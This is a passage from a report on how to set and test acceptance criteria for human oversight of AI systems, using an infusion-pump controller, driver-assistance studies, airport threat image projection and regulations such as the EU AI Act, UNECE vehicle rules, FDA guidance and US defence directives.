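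The hospital could test how much the timing of a failure matters by having half the nurses meet it in the first hour of a shift and the other half in the tenth. If the early group corrects 95% of failures and the late group 85%, the pass mark should apply to the late group, and the hospital should expect performance to be lower still when failures are months apart. Requiring 95% in such a trial to get 90% on the ward would be reasonable, although the size of that margin is a judgement until there are data from the ward.

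Better AI makes it harder to predict whether a trial's result will hold in operation. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect surprising events in aviation to become rarer and less alike as automation improves. Testers will then have fewer past failures to recreate in trials.

### Choosing the failures and the conditions

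The mix of failures in a trial can decide whether a system passes. In the earlier example, nurses corrected 98% of failures that triggered an alert and 30% of silent ones. If 95% of the failures in a trial trigger an alert, nurses will correct about 95% overall and the system will pass. If only 80% of failures on the ward trigger an alert, nurses there will correct about 84%. The developer could choose an unrepresentative mix unintentionally, because failures with alerts are easier to script.

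The safest solution is to set a separate pass mark for each important kind of failure. If the hospital wants one overall figure, it should weight the trial results by how often each kind occurs in operation. The trial should also include some failures that are rare but especially harmful, and some that nobody has seen before. It should reproduce each failure's normal side effects, such as the other alarms that a slipped pressure sensor may set off. Boeing made the mistake of leaving out such effects when it tested the 737 MAX.

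The trial should include the workload and fatigue that nurses will face in operation. A nurse who has just received a new patient may be more likely to miss a wrong dose than one who is steadily busy, so testers should introduce some failures when workload changes. They should also run some trials at the end of real night shifts. If that is unsafe or too expensive, the hospital can at first use the controller only in the conditions tested.

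Participants should resemble the people who will do the job, including the less experienced ones. Selecting nurses at random from the staff list is better than asking for volunteers, because nurses who volunteer for a trial of new technology may be unusually interested in it. If some of the selected nurses decline, the hospital should report how many, and whether they differ in experience from those who took part.

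### How nuclear plants do it

Nuclear integrated system validation is the most developed procedure for these choices. O'Hara and colleagues organise it around four forms of validity: whether the test includes the parts of the real system that matter, whether the measures cover the performance that matters for safety, whether the way the test was run could have produced the result, and whether the data support the conclusion statistically. Failing on any one of these can make a trial worthless, even if it does well on the other three.

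O'Hara and Wachtel's *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems* recommends sampling scenarios along three dimensions. Plant conditions range from normal operation to accidents, including multiple failures at once, which go beyond what the plant's designers had to plan for. Personnel tasks include following procedures and working out what to do from contradictory evidence. Situational factors are conditions known to make people fail, such as fatigue, a change in workload or a second fault hidden behind the first. Each scenario combines several of these. Testing only the accidents the plant was designed for would leave out the situations in which the crew is most needed.

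Real operating crews take part, with the same mix of roles as on shift. O'Hara and Wachtel warn against substituting engineers or instructors, and against using members of the design team, people from earlier evaluations, only volunteers, or crews chosen because they are good. A plant usually has more scenarios than a crew can complete, so each crew gets a balanced selection, and the order varies between crews. With three crews and three scenarios, the orders could be A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so that each scenario comes first, second and third once. Otherwise a scenario might look easy only because crews always did it last.

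The simulator of the main control room has to be complete and closely match the real room's appearance and the real plant's behaviour. Less fidelity may be enough for a remote control station, depending on how much the actions taken there matter for safety and whether their timing affects the test. A hospital could apply the same reasoning by making the pump, its alarms and the patient's response to the drug realistic, without reproducing details such as wall colour.

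The people who run the test can also spoil it. A tester who knows a failure is coming may alert the crew by looking up at the wrong moment. The procedure therefore calls for written scripts, trained testers and a validation team independent of the designers. Where possible, neither the crew nor the tester working with them should know what to expect.

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) treats some measures as pass-or-fail, and if a crew fails one, the team has to resolve the failure before it can call the design validated. If a crew falls short on other measures, the team separately assesses how serious each problem is and what to do about it. This is a good rule for the infusion trial too. The trial would still pass with two misses among 61 nurses, but if both happened because the screen had locked, the hospital should fix the lock anyway.

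The procedure provides weak statistical evidence because plants test a few crews in many different scenarios, so there are few results under the same conditions. If six crews all pass a scenario, we can be 95% confident only that at least 61% of crews would pass it. O'Hara and Wachtel accept that rigorous statistics are often impossible and suggest judging whether crews passed with enough margin. That may be the only option for a control room with a handful of crews. A hospital with hundreds of nurses can copy the sampling and the scripts, and still test enough people to get a useful estimate of the pass rate.

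### Steering errors in real traffic

Another way to make a trial realistic is to run it in the real environment. Witt, Raisch and colleagues did this at BMW in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. Twenty drivers used what appeared to be a hands-free system on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat had extra pedals and mirrors and could secretly make the car drift towards the shoulder.

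Each driver experienced two drifts, the first with an urgent warning and the second without. Two videos were missing, which left 18 drivers to analyse. They reacted within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, and significantly faster with the warning. By the second drift, drivers already knew that the car could drift. Without that experience, the difference might have been larger.

All the drivers controlled both drifts, with no crashes or near-crashes. Eighteen successes out of 18 would show, at 95% confidence, that at least 85% of drivers can do so. But some drivers steered so strongly that the safety driver helped to stabilise the car. The safety driver never had to act first, so the study is convincing evidence that the drivers noticed and reacted, but weaker evidence that they would all have completed the recovery alone. An acceptance criterion should specify in advance whether a recovery with help counts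 as a success.

The researchers triggered drifts only when the driver was attentive, traffic was light and nothing was in the car's path. These safety precautions were sensible, but they removed the conditions in which people are most likely to fail. Witt and colleagues state that the result applies to attentive drivers. To extend it to all drivers, a carmaker would have to know how often drivers are inattentive while using the system, and test inattentive drivers in a simulator or on a closed track. A follow-up study found that drivers reacted faster when the car drifted close to another object, so the light traffic may have lengthened reaction times.

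After the drive, eight of the 18 said that the system, not the driver, was responsible for driving. Four thought they didn't have to monitor the road all the time, and four believed the system would always warn them early. They had still watched the road and reacted quickly. That is reassuring for the half-hour or so of assisted driving, but these beliefs could easily make drivers less attentive after six months without a single drift. First-time users held most of these beliefs. Seven of the 11 thought the system was responsible, compared with one of the seven regular users of similar systems.

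### Comparing designs in simulation

A trial also fixes how the AI and the operator share the work. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated what happens when that division of work changes. In their scenario, a drone scans the roads ahead, a human or an AI judges whether each road is clear of mines, and an unmanned ground vehicle drives down the chosen one. The AI is faster, but its accuracy varies more with the terrain.

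In one design, the human either approves the AI's recommended route or replaces it with a safer one that adds no more than 15% to the expected travel time. In another, the AI presents several routes and the human selects one. In other modelled designs, the human can veto a route, set the AI to be cautious or aggressive, or step in only when the AI delegates a decision. The choice of design significantly affected travel time and risk, even though the AI was the same. The environment also had a significant effect on both. Making the map larger changed how some designs compared with others, even though mines were just as common and the human and AI were just as confident.

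Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* illustrates the trade-off with an earlier version of the model. The AI alone took 76 minutes on average and hit at least one mine in a fifth of the runs. When a human reviewed its judgements and took over the doubtful ones, the pair took 102 minutes and hit no mines. Humans working alone also hit none but took longer.

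No people took part in either version. The simulated humans follow rules, such as becoming more willing to accept the AI's judgement each time it is right and less willing after a mine. Because the simulated experts in the earlier version never hit a mine, giving them the doubtful cases predictably helped. The simulation therefore can't show that a real operator would approve or select routes well. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, proposes using it instead to decide which designs deserve a trial with people and which variables that trial should include. In acceptance testing, a pass for a nurse who approves doses should likewise not count for a nurse who chooses between three doses, or for a ward with twice as many beds.

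### What changes after acceptance

A system can change after it passes a good trial. The developer may update the AI, and a model that fails less often can still make the human-AI system less safe if it fails in unfamiliar ways. Suppose the old controller failed once per 100 patient-days and nurses corrected 90% of those failures. The new one fails half as often, but half of its failures are of a new kind that nurses correct only 30% of the time. They still correct 90% of the rest. Uncorrected failures therefore double, from 0.1 to 0.2 per 100 patient-days.

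The operators change as well. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people did several flight-simulator tasks while an automated system monitored for engine problems and sometimes missed them. People caught 82% of the missed problems when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it was constant. Nurses are likely to become less attentive too after a controller has worked steadily for months, and a one-day trial can't show by how much.

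Operators may also lose the skills they need to take over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors were all very experienced, but the share of these examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

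The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop, and three months is a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The result is still a warning for any hospital that relies on its staff as the backup. Under the infusion criterion, the ward keeps manual control if the system fails the trial, which is safe only while nurses can still adjust the drip well by hand.

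Some skills fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found that airline pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Regular practice for nurses should therefore include working out the right dose and questioning a reading, as well as operating the pump by hand.

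The mission can change even if the system stays the same. If the hospital starts using the controller for sicker patients, and an uncorrected failure is three times as likely to injure them, the nurses' required success rate rises from 90% to the 97% calculated earlier. Nurses who perform as well as they did in the trial may no longer meet the requirement. The data the AI receives can also drift away from its training data. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, gives the example of a system trained on old images that labels a school as a weapons facility.

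### Measuring rare interventions at work

A hospital that waits for real failures will be slow to notice any of this. A ward with ten patients on the controller would see about 37 failures a year. If override effectiveness fell from 90% to 70%, misses would rise from about four to 11 a year, and staff might never find out about some of them.

Airports have a solution to a similar problem. Real bombs in luggage are so rare that a screener may never see one, so airports can't judge screeners by how many they find. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to respond as if it were real. The software then reveals that the threat was fictional and records whether the screener caught it. This gives the airport a continuous measure of detection during normal work, and gives the screener practice and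 immediate feedback.

The results can also show which working conditions cause misses. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) analysed four months of such data. Detection was worse on longer shifts when many bags were passing through, and it began to decline within the first ten minutes of those busy shifts. A laboratory trial could easily have missed this combined effect of shift length and bag volume.

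The measurements have their own biases. Screeners may learn to recognise old or badly inserted pictures. A high score shows that screeners spot threats, but not that the bag is searched well afterwards. The airport also has to count the harmless bags that screeners stop, which are the equivalent of needless overrides. Inserting threats also makes them more common, which probably keeps screeners more alert for as long as the insertions continue. An organisation that accepts a system based on results with insertions should therefore treat the insertions as part of the system and not switch them off to save time.

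The method transfers most easily to operators who approve outputs, because software can add a wrong recommendation to the list, block it from taking effect and reveal it after the operator decides. It is riskier for the infusion controller, because a false reading on a real patient's screen would hide the true one. The hospital could instead add a simulated patient to the ward's display, occasionally give that patient a wrong dose and remove the patient whenever a real alarm sounds. The nurse may guess that the patient isn't real, so the result would probably be somewhat too good, but it would still show a decline.

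If 40 nurses each faced one such failure a month, the hospital would have 120 results every quarter. If those results were independent, up to six misses would still support the 90% threshold at 95% confidence. With three results per nurse and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, however, they would be equivalent to only about 75 independent results, so the hospital should allow no more than two or three misses. Either way, it would learn far more in three months than it could from a year of real failures.

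### Which changes need a new trial

Cummings argues for routine testing with people after deployment whenever there are "meaningful software changes" or the environment changes, and adds that someone still needs to define "meaningful". A sensible definition would cover any change that affects something the trial result depended on: how often the AI fails and in what way, what the operator sees, how much time there is, who the operator is, or how much harm a miss does. The number of changed lines of code is a poor guide, since a small change can have unexpected effects.

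| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New AI model or retraining | Run the old and new versions on the same stored cases; hold a new human trial if the new one fails in new ways or leaves less time |
| New display, alarm, control or division of work | New human trial for every kind of failure it affects |
| Different staff, less training or more patients per nurse | New human trial with those staff or that workload |
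| New patients, drug or ward | Recalculate the threshold first; hold a new trial if it rises above what nurses have shown, or if their task changes |
| New sensor or a shift in the data | Measure the AI's failure rate again, then treat it like a new model |
| Inserted failures show a decline, or a serious miss occurs that the trial didn't cover | Restrict use, find the cause, correct it and repeat the trial |
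| No known change for a set period, such as a year | Repeat a small trial, including manual work without the AI |

Correcting the spelling on a help page needs none of this. For anything less obvious, someone other than the developer should decide whether a change needs it, because the developer has the most to lose from a delay. Each new version should always be compared with the version that passed the trial, because small changes add up.

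The hospital also needs a contract that lets it refuse or postpone an update. Otherwise, the supplier could change the model overnight and the ward may end up using an untested system, even if the hospital has a rule about new trials. Security fixes are a difficult exception because waiting for a new trial with 61 nurses could leave the pump open to attack. The hospital can install the fix and return to manual control, or to a narrower use it can justify, until it has the trial results.

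## What do current rules and standards require?

No regulator specifies what share of the infusion controller's failures the hospital's nurses must correct. The nearest published figures are probably the 90% and 99% controllability classes in ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for carmakers. Regulators set numerical requirements mostly for things that are easier to measure, such as how soon a car must warn a driver who looks away. Otherwise they prescribe a procedure for gathering evidence, or set a goal and leave the developer to show that the system meets it.

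### The EU lists abilities without thresholds

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and AI used in hiring or education. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider (usually the developer) to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The law does not specify how to test these abilities, so the second column gives a suggested hospital test for each one.

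| The overseer must be able to | What a hospital could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Comprehension scores; share of AI failures noticed |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the AI too much (automation bias) | Wrong doses that nurses accept with the AI but would reject without it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Right and wrong answers about what a dose change means |
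| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Override effectiveness and needless overrides |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Time until the dose is back in the safe range |

Providers have to enable overseers to do these things only "as appropriate and proportionate". If only 60% of nurses press a working stop button in time, the better reading is that the system breaks the article's first paragraph, which requires effective oversight. But a provider could argue that the button and a clear manual enable nurses to intervene. Even under the better reading, someone would have to decide how many late nurses make oversight ineffective. Oversight measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which is consistent with the risk relation but gives no values for it.

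Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets only one numerical requirement for human oversight. When an AI system identifies someone remotely, for instance from a camera image, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no accuracy requirement for either person, and it allows exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work where the two-person requirement is considered disproportionate under the law.

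Article 9 of the same Act comes closer to an acceptance criterion. Before selling a high-risk system, providers must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose and that they have set themselves in advance. Article 9 doesn't mention override effectiveness, but a provider that relies on nurses to control a risk has little basis for calling that risk acceptable without testing whether they can control it.

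It is less clear how anyone will check compliance. An inspector could use a checklist with items such as "the system has a stop button". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says this would be simple but may not reduce the risks the Act is meant to address. A complete checklist would also be hard to write, because it could cover anything from the overseer's skills to the longest permitted shift. It is also not settled how often someone should repeat the assessment. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complained that nobody says exactly how to carry out or enforce the oversight duty.

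### Later dates and a draft standard

Article 14 does not yet bind most of these systems because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. They were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in technical standards and national arrangements as reasons for the changes. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

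According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The infusion controller would probably fall under the later date. The European Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection, so a medical device might meet some of them through medical-device rules.

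The full high-risk regime no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write the same requirements into the machinery regulation, and they should apply by August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). An industrial robot and a recruitment system may therefore face similar oversight duties under different laws.

European standards bodies are drafting a standard to fill in the detail of Article 14. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has clauses relevant to acceptance testing on reaction time, cases where a person can't technically intervene in real time, overloaded overseers, and testing for automation bias. It also covers the functions that let a person override an output, reverse it or bring the system to a safe state. The draft distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review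 after the event, which is useful because each needs a different trial.

According to DIN's project listing, the draft applies to every sector. A single reaction time could hardly suit both an infusion pump and a system that ranks job applications, so a general standard can sensibly do no more than require providers to determine their own figure and test it. DIN took public comments until 7 October 2026. Once the standard is final and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, was also a draft when DIN's *Information technology* (2025) invited comments on it, but as guidance it would not impose requirements.

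The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended one, along with prior approval for high-risk systems. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's finding that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". For automated decisions about people, the committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the AI's output. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act within the time available. A trial should test for these conditions, but they remain goals, and the committee's recommendations do not bind the government.

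### UN vehicle rules fix the seconds

UN vehicle regulations contain the most numerical requirements. A forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes them, and many countries, including those of the EU, use them to approve new models before sale. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible and must keep watching the road.

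The car must monitor the driver's eyes and hands, and the regulation sets a time limit for each response. The next table adds up the limits for speeds above 10 km/h.

| Latest time | If the driver looks away | If the driver lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger warning | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
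| Alert to take control | 13 s | None required |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

At 108 km/h, a car can travel 150 metres before it must give the first request to a driver who has looked away, and 540 metres before it must begin to stop by itself. The regulation does not derive these limits from an experiment or from a tolerable level of harm.

The limits control how long a driver may be inattentive. They don't show that an attentive driver can correct a steering error in time, which an acceptance criterion has to establish. UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring can't directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. It also expects that drivers will supervise less as systems improve.

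For the steering error itself, the regulation requires only that the manufacturer design the system so that the driver can control its actions, including its failures, allowing for the driver's likely reaction time. UNECE sets no minimum percentage for controllability. The manufacturer describes its design to the approval authority, which assesses it. UNECE generally uses the phrase "shall be designed to" for requirements that inspectors can check more easily by examining the design than by measuring performance.

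The regulation is stricter about the override mechanism. A driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the system must give up speed control and not resume it until the driver takes a separate action. Testers can check both requirements without recruiting ordinary drivers. The requirement on comprehension is weaker. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits in plain language, but UNECE admits that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand the explanation.

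UN Regulation No 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways and the driver can look away until the car requests a takeover. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, and it must make the warning more urgent within the first four seconds. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. The regulation does not specify what share of drivers must take over successfully within the ten seconds, or explain how that figure was derived.

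Regulation 157 contains a benchmark for human performance but applies it to the automated car. An annex describes a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in, begins braking 0.75 seconds later and brakes at up to 0.774 g. Authorities can use this model to judge which collisions the automated car should avoid. The modelled driver is already watching the road, so it would be a serious mistake to use the same total of 1.15 seconds for a driver who has to look up from a film.

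The UN's rules for fully automated driving, whose draft text an expert group approved in January 2026, depend much less on fixed times, which makes sense because these vehicles may have no driver to warn. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and show that it manages safety properly throughout the vehicle's life.

### Medical regulators ask why people failed

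In its main guidance on human factors, from 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if someone does them wrongly or not at all. Correcting a harmful dose on the infusion pump would be one. The manufacturer then tests the finished design with representative users in realistic conditions, normally with at least 15 people from each distinct user group.

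The FDA does not accept a pass rate alone as proof of safety. The manufacturer has to investigate every error and close call on a critical task, ask participants what happened, and decide whether a design change could reduce the risk. If 14 of 15 nurses stop a pump and the other presses "resume" because the two buttons look alike, the manufacturer cannot use the 93% success rate to justify keeping the buttons.

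The number 15 comes from research on finding faults in software. In a 2003 study, Laura Faulkner drew random groups from 60 people who had tested the same program. Groups of 15 found at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average. This supports using 15 people to look for design faults, although they can miss rarer ones. A problem that affects one user in ten has about a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people. A sample of 15 is harder to justify for deciding whether a system passes, because even if all 15 people succeed, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 82% of users would.

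A hospital that needs 90% override effectiveness therefore needs a larger trial as well as the FDA's investigation of errors. The same participants can take part in both.

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices (2015, amended in 2020), sets out a similar procedure. Manufacturers identify how using the device could lead to harm, test designs during development, and evaluate the final design. The standard does not set a number of participants or a success rate. Manufacturers judge the remaining risk under a companion standard, ISO 14971, which requires them to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. For infusion pumps, a 2014 FDA guidance also recommends submitting a safety case.

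The FDA has started to apply the same thinking to AI. In 2021 it joined the Canadian and British regulators in publishing ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to focus on the performance of the human and the AI as a team. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to cover the user interface and how the device performs when its intended users operate it, as well as the accuracy of the model, but it does not set a minimum level of performance for the team.

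Another FDA guidance, from December 2024, lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for specified changes to an AI. The manufacturer must describe each change, how it will test the new version, and the acceptance criteria that version must meet. This is one of the clearest cases of a regulator asking for acceptance criteria before the test results are known. For the infusion controller, the criteria should cover the nurses' performance as well as the model's.

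### Aviation counts machine failures but assumes the crew responds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. The proposal builds on a 2024 concept paper that divides AI into levels. At Level 1, the AI assists a person. At Level 2, the person and the AI work as a team. They either cooperate, with tasks divided in advance, or collaborate on a shared goal and adjust the division as they go. More demanding forms of teaming have more objectives for explanation, communication and shared situational awareness. Applicants must show that they meet these objectives, but EASA has not proposed a general minimum for how often the person must catch the AI's failures.

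Under EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic equipment failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. EASA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so engineers may instead assume that the crew will respond correctly if a failure is clear, there is enough time, and the response takes no exceptional skill or strength.

Assuming that crews always correct a failure sets override effectiveness to 100% in the risk relation. Suppose an automated function fails dangerously once in ten million flight hours, and every uncorrected failure destroys the aircraft. To meet the limit of one in a billion, crews would have to correct 99% of the failures. If engineers assume that crews always succeed, the function passes however often it fails. Such an assumption proved wrong in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. EASA's objectives for AI could improve on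 it if applicants have to test how pilots respond, but an applicant who only argues that the explanations are clear would still be assuming that pilots respond correctly.

### US defence rules demand testing and name the approvers

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It permits such weapons subject to review, so a person does not have to approve every target.

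The directive's testing duties are more specific, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) summarises them. Weapons must go through realistic testing that includes analysis of unexpected behaviour. After the first operational test, developers must test any further changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more testing. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements, but the guidebook's summary does not express that confidence as a percentage.

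An earlier guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), explains why a percentage would be difficult. It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small differences in the input, and developers alter the systems quickly, so evaluators can't easily generalise from particular tests. The guidebook calls for testers to get involved early and make sure each requirement has a workable test programme. It also calls for early testing of human-machine teaming and of whether people's trust matches what the system can do.

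The September guidebook concludes that models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". It suggests measuring situation awareness, communication, and whether everyone knows who is in control, and says that reaction time and accuracy may be too crude for complex operations. It also recommends judging autonomous systems against existing standards for human operators, but the tools for doing so are still in development, and such standards may not exist for a new kind of task.

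Some of the guidebook's advice is easy to turn into a trial. Where a person approves the AI's recommendations, testers should check whether the interface lets that person make an informed decision. Where a person supervises, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person then responds effectively. A trial designed around alerts would leave out failures that don't raise one.

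The guidebook also recommends task-based certification, in which a system qualifies gradually, as a human trainee does. Testers can approve the system for use on one task once it has performed that task successfully in testing, while withholding approval for others. The hospital could likewise accept the infusion controller for small dose changes first.

A case in the same guidebook gives good reason not to treat a completed procedure as proof of safety. A team preparing to fly an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network had already completed the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before the flight, experts used system-theoretic process analysis to examine how people, software and aircraft controlled one another. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers between human and machine had been ambiguous, and the manoeuvre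 meant to return control safely to a person was possibly unsafe. This is only one case, and it was reported by people who favour the method.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Each of these systems will still cause some harm after it meets its acceptance criteria. The regimes differ in who must decide that this amount of harm is acceptable.

| Rules | What they fix for the human side | Who accepts the remaining risk |
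|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A goal, with thresholds left to the provider | The provider; for some products an outside body checks the assessment |
| UN vehicle regulations | Numbers for warnings and steering force; a goal for controllability | The approval authority, on the manufacturer's evidence |
| FDA and IEC 62366-1 | A procedure, with 15 users per group by FDA custom | The manufacturer, then the FDA if it authorises the device |
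| EASA | Mostly goals and procedures | EASA, when it certifies the product |
| Directive 3000.09 | A goal for human judgement and duties to test | Senior defence officials |

The Department of Defense requires three officials to approve any autonomous weapon that needs this review before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Naming the officials makes it harder for an organisation to accept a risk without anyone having decided to.

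In the civilian regimes, the company that wants to sell the system is the first to judge whether its risk is acceptable. The hospital has to make its own judgement, because the company may have assumed more nurses or quieter shifts than the ward has. A regulator's approval allows the hospital to buy the controller, but someone at the hospital, preferably named in the acceptance criterion, still has to accept the risk of using it with the ward's nurses and patients.

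### Should the rules fix a number?

Fixed numbers have advantages. Anyone with the right instrument can check whether a driver needs more than 50 newtons of force to override the steering, and a manufacturer can't negotiate the limit after a bad result. Small companies know what they have to achieve without hiring safety analysts. Buyers can also compare products that have passed the same test.

Rules that set only goals for human oversight can let an organisation claim oversight that doesn't work. Crick cites a 2022 review by Ben Green of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that many of these policies assume people can do what the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that this may give false reassurance about a flawed system. A minimum success rate would at least force someone to test whether the oversight works.

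But a single required success rate would be wrong for most systems, because the rate a system needs depends on how often its AI fails. A legal minimum of 90% would allow an infusion controller that needs 99%, and could exclude one that is safe enough without supervision.

Numerical requirements can also remain in place after the reasons for them are gone, as aviation's three-second figure did. They also lead companies to concentrate on whatever the rule measures. A carmaker that has to issue a warning after five seconds will make sure that it does, but may spend less on finding out whether the warning helps. The Defense Department considers measures of human-AI teaming immature, so a legal threshold set today could commit an industry to the wrong measure for decades.

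The usual alternative is to set a goal and require evidence tailored to each system. This approach can account for how often the AI fails, how much time the operator has and how serious the harm would be. Its weakness is that the developer designs much of the test its own system must pass, so the regulator needs enough expertise to notice an easy scenario or a convenient assumption, and enough independence to reject it.

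A rule could prescribe how developers set a threshold rather than the threshold itself. It would require them to state the tolerable harm, derive the threshold from it, test operators on the AI's own failures and publish the result. An independent reviewer would approve the plan before the trial. Article 9 of the AI Act already requires thresholds in advance, and the FDA asks for acceptance criteria before some changes to an AI. Neither clearly requires a threshold for the operator who is supposed to catch the AI's failures, so that would be the most valuable addition.

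Regulators could still set minimum figures for narrow tasks that many people perform in similar conditions. Steering a car back into its lane on a motorway is a good candidate, much better than supervising an infusion controller on one kind of ward, because car manufacturers sell similar systems in large numbers and regulators can collect data from all of them.

The main objection to requiring a tailored number is cost. A trial with 61 nurses is a lot to ask of a small company whose product can do little harm. Regulators can limit the cost by using the kind of screening the NRC uses and asking for a full trial only where a missed failure could do serious harm.

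## What would the criteria be for one system on three missions?

Suppose a company flies small uncrewed cargo aircraft and an AI chooses their routes. A remote operator supervises one aircraft on a screen and can change its route or abort the flight. The AI makes about ten route choices per flight hour. Once per 1,000 flight hours, it makes a dangerous one, such as heading for a crane missing from its map. The company wants to fly missions over farmland, a town and an open-air crowd. This example and its figures are invented.

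The table applies the risk relation to each mission, assuming that every dangerous choice the operator fails to correct ends in a crash.

| | Farmland | Town | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | One aircraft lost per 10,000 hours | One fatal accident per million hours | One fatal accident per million hours |
| Share of crashes that kill | Close to zero | 5% | 50% |
| Crashes allowed | One per 10,000 hours | One per 50,000 hours | One per 500,000 hours |
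| Misses allowed | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| Required override effectiveness | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Successes in a row, 95% confidence | 29 | 149 | 1,497 |

Over the town, one crash in 20 kills someone, so the limit allows one crash per 50,000 hours. Without supervision the AI would cause 50 crashes in that time, and the operator may miss only one of them.

The share of crashes that kill depends mostly on how many people are underneath. *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) multiplies the probability of a crash by the number of people hit and the chance that a hit is fatal. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) put the area in which a crash could kill at 6.5 m² for aircraft up to 1 metre across and 65 m² for those up to 3 metres. If this area is 10 m² for the company's aircraft, it contains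 0.05 people on average in a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, and 0.5 in a crowd ten times as dense. These averages give the rough figures of 5% and 50%, which assume that everyone in the area dies and nobody is under a roof.

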